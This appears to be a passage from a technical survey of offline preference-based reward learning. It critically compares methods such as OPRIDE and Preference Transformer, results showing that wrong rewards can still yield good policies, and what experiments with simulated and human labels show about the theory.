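OPRL chooses questions on which the learned rewards disagree, while Preference Transformer, a transformer-based reward model, learns from random questions. Information-directed reward learning and OPRIDE choose questions whose answers help identify the best policy. These two methods did far better on Meta-World than the other two, which supports the argument for asking only about policies that might be best.

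The Meta-World lead over information-directed learning looks solid. OPRIDE's ten printed scores average 67.3, not 65.3, and across all 24 tasks in the appendix it averages 61.3 against 52.5 and scores higher on 21. The 4-point AntMaze lead is less secure, because two-thirds of it comes from the two tasks in the largest maze, and on one of these OPRIDE scores 27.5 with a spread of 12.5.

OPRIDE combines its query rule with a lowered discount factor, which acts as a form of pessimism. Yang and colleagues separate the two on seven Meta-World tasks, whose scores average as follows:

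| Query rule | Discount factor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | 45.8 |
| Random | Lowered where values are uncertain | 58.1 |
| Reward disagreement | Lowered where values are uncertain | 56.8 |
| Value disagreement (OPRIDE) | Lowered where values are uncertain | 83.5 |

Changing the discount factor adds about 12 points, and OPRIDE's questions add another 25. Choosing questions where the rewards disagree does no better than choosing them at random. About two-thirds of the gain from better questions comes from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object. On the peg task, the score rises from 13.8 to 79.0.

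The ablation doesn't test OPRIDE's queries with an ordinary discount factor, so it can't show whether they would work as well without the extra pessimism. Another table compares lowering the discount factor with penalising the reward. Its penalised-reward figures are identical to those for Provable Data Sharing with random queries, so the query rule changes along with the penalty. These experiments also separate the offline algorithm from the query rule, rather than dynamics error from reward error. The lower discount factor, for instance, is part of the offline algorithm, but Yang and colleagues introduced it to limit the damage from a reward estimate that is too high.

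Varying the number of comparisons gives better evidence about the dominant error. In the hammer task, OPRIDE's score rose from 50.3 with 10 comparisons to 75.9 with 20, but only to 79.9 with 100. In a disassembly task, it rose from 26.6 with 10 to 37.2 with 50 and 38.3 with 100. Once the score levels off, having too few comparisons is no longer the main problem. The remaining loss could come from the dynamics, the offline algorithm, or gaps in the logged pairs that no number of comparisons can fill. Training with the true reward would help distinguish these, but Yang and colleagues do not report it.

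### Good policies from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, using the true reward, a zero reward, random rewards or the negated reward. On many standard datasets, the wrong rewards still produced good policies, occasionally better than those trained with the true reward.

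Li and colleagues' explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. In a penalised reward such as $R(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, setting $R$ to zero leaves only the penalty, so the best policy stays where uncertainty is low. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot has to move forward and the episode ends if it falls, so the longest logged trajectories are mostly the best ones. A policy that tries to stay within the logged states for as long as possible learns not to fall, even without a reward for staying upright. They call this tendency a survival instinct.

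Suppose the logs cover the optimal policy, and every policy that stays within the logged states and nearly maximises the wrong reward has a true value within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. They also prove that, in this case, a sufficiently pessimistic learner given the wrong reward and enough data loses little more than $\epsilon$.

Suppose all 10,000 recorded patients in the invented hospital started with B, and 80 per cent of them stabilised. A pessimistic learner puts B's success rate at about 0.79 or higher but can't rule out zero for A. In the worst case, starting with A is worth 0.4 and starting with B is worth 1.03 minus the side-effect penalty, so the learner picks B for any penalty below 0.63. If it allows for penalties up to 0.49, the reward term of its bound is 0.39, but its actual loss is zero. Comparisons would improve the guarantee, but patients would still start with B.

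Training with wrong rewards gave much worse results when a policy could stay within the logged data in many different ways. The "medium-replay" datasets for the hopper and a two-legged walker mix trajectories from many policies, and training with the true reward generally gave better results on them. In HalfCheetah, every logged trajectory has 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality, and training with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Li and colleagues conclude that diverse data can hurt when the reward is poor. More diverse logs can reduce the dynamics term by covering better policies, but they also give a learner with a wrong reward more bad policies to choose from.

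One way to measure how far a dataset makes up for a wrong reward is to train policies on zero, random and negated rewards, then divide the optimal return by the gap between it and the worst of these policies' returns. If the optimal return is 100 and the worst policy earns 80, the result is 5. If the worst policy earns nothing, the result is 1, and the learner needs a good reward.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* similarly reports that, on many offline benchmarks, replacing all the rewards with zero or a constant gave results as good as the true rewards, so a high score on them is no evidence that the reward was learned well. It therefore keeps the datasets on which these trivial rewards do badly, which tend to contain varied behaviour or several tasks, and adds new ones. In one new test, the data come from a simulated robot moving between random points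 in a maze. A person preferred segments that went counter-clockwise, and the resulting policy circled the maze. No trajectory in the data made a complete circuit, so staying close to the data could not have produced this behaviour.

These findings affect how much weight to give the earlier results. HalfCheetah has no bias towards long trajectories, so Sim-OPRL's comparisons probably did matter there. By contrast, Yang and colleagues also report scores for the walker on medium-expert data, where all four methods fall between 108.3 and 110.3. We can learn little about their questions from such a narrow range.

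### Can a learned reward be worse than none?

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with wrong rewards on seven of their Meta-World tasks. Combining those results with their main tables gives the following averages:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| True reward, negated | 17.8 |
| Random | 36.2 |
| Zero | 36.7 |
| Learned by OPRL | 12.2 |
| Learned by Preference Transformer | 26.9 |
| Learned by information-directed reward learning | 45.7 |
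| Learned by OPRIDE | 60.2 |

With ten comparisons, two of the four methods did worse than a learner with no reward, and OPRL did worse than one with the true reward negated. Some of the difference may come from software, because Yang and colleagues ran the learners with wrong rewards using Li and colleagues' published code. Still, the table suggests that a reward learned from very few answers can pull a policy away from good behaviour it would otherwise have learned from the logs.

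OPRIDE's advantage also varies widely between tasks. Its ten comparisons added almost nothing on the pushing task, where it scored 59.1 against 57.5 with zero reward, or on the soccer task, where it scored 45.4 against 44.0 with the negated reward. On the sweeping task, they raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5. Yang and colleagues attribute OPRIDE's overall lead to harder data, since only 5 per cent of their trajectories came from the noisy scripted controller, while all of Li and colleagues' came from a scripted controller with or without noise.

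*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* provides further evidence that reward error can be small. It compares the Kalman-filter method with four other ways of representing uncertainty on 12 datasets of simulated robots and mazes, giving each learner 68 comparisons. Over the course of learning, the Kalman filter predicted held-out preferences clearly better than three of the alternatives. But averaged across the datasets, policies trained on the different learned rewards reached similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of a policy trained on the true reward.

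The remaining loss on these datasets must therefore come mostly from something other than the reward. The similar results of the five methods do not prove that they all learned the reward well, because several of the datasets involve the hopper and the walker, where training can succeed even with a wrong reward. In either case, a better query rule would have improved the results only slightly.

### How far the experiments test the theory

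The experiments support several of the trends that the bounds predict. More logged data reduces the number of comparisons needed, and questions about promising policies are more useful than questions about uncertain rewards. The experiments don't test the size of the bounds. With a maximum return of 1 and the constants assumed earlier, Sim-OPRL's theorem requires about 26,000 comparisons for a reward term of 0.2. In the sepsis simulator, 225 comparisons were enough to come within 20 points out of 100. The scales are not strictly comparable, but a bound that is about 100 times too high is not useful for deciding how many questions to ask.

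The experiments also cannot check the coverage coefficients directly. Pace and colleagues point out that these coefficients are hard to measure because they involve whole classes of models. Instead, they varied the density ratio, which is only an upper limit on the coefficient in the bound.

In nearly all these experiments, the labels come from a program that knows the true reward, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. People can tire, change their minds or care about something that the reward leaves out. The subspace study adds noise that makes roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the labels wrong, but it still generates them from one fixed reward through the Bradley–Terry formula, so such tests cannot show what happens when that formula is wrong.

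The researchers also set the degree of pessimism by hand. Yang and colleagues lower the discount factor to 0.7 for the 30 per cent of cases with the most uncertain values. Both settings gave the best scores on all four tasks where they tried alternatives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the score for picking objects from a bin fell from 93.3 to 74.8. An offline learner could not choose these settings by comparing scores, because it cannot try out the policies.

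### Answers from people

Two of these studies include larger tests with human answers. Yang and colleagues recruited 15 people with gaming experience, each of whom made 50 comparisons in each of five Atari games. OPRIDE scored highest in every game, with 256.7 in Breakout against 153.7 for information-directed learning. The test shows that OPRIDE can learn from human answers, but it does not show that ten answers are enough, because the volunteers gave 750 per game. Yang and colleagues say that OPRIDE selected the questions but do not say how the other methods obtained their answers, so the source of the advantage is unclear.

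*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports a less encouraging result on existing labels from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted the workers' preferences well, and none did better with selected queries than with random ones. This is probably because the workers wanted different things, while each method assumed a single reward. A hospital that pooled answers from several clinicians could face the same problem, and none of the query rules tested here would solve it.
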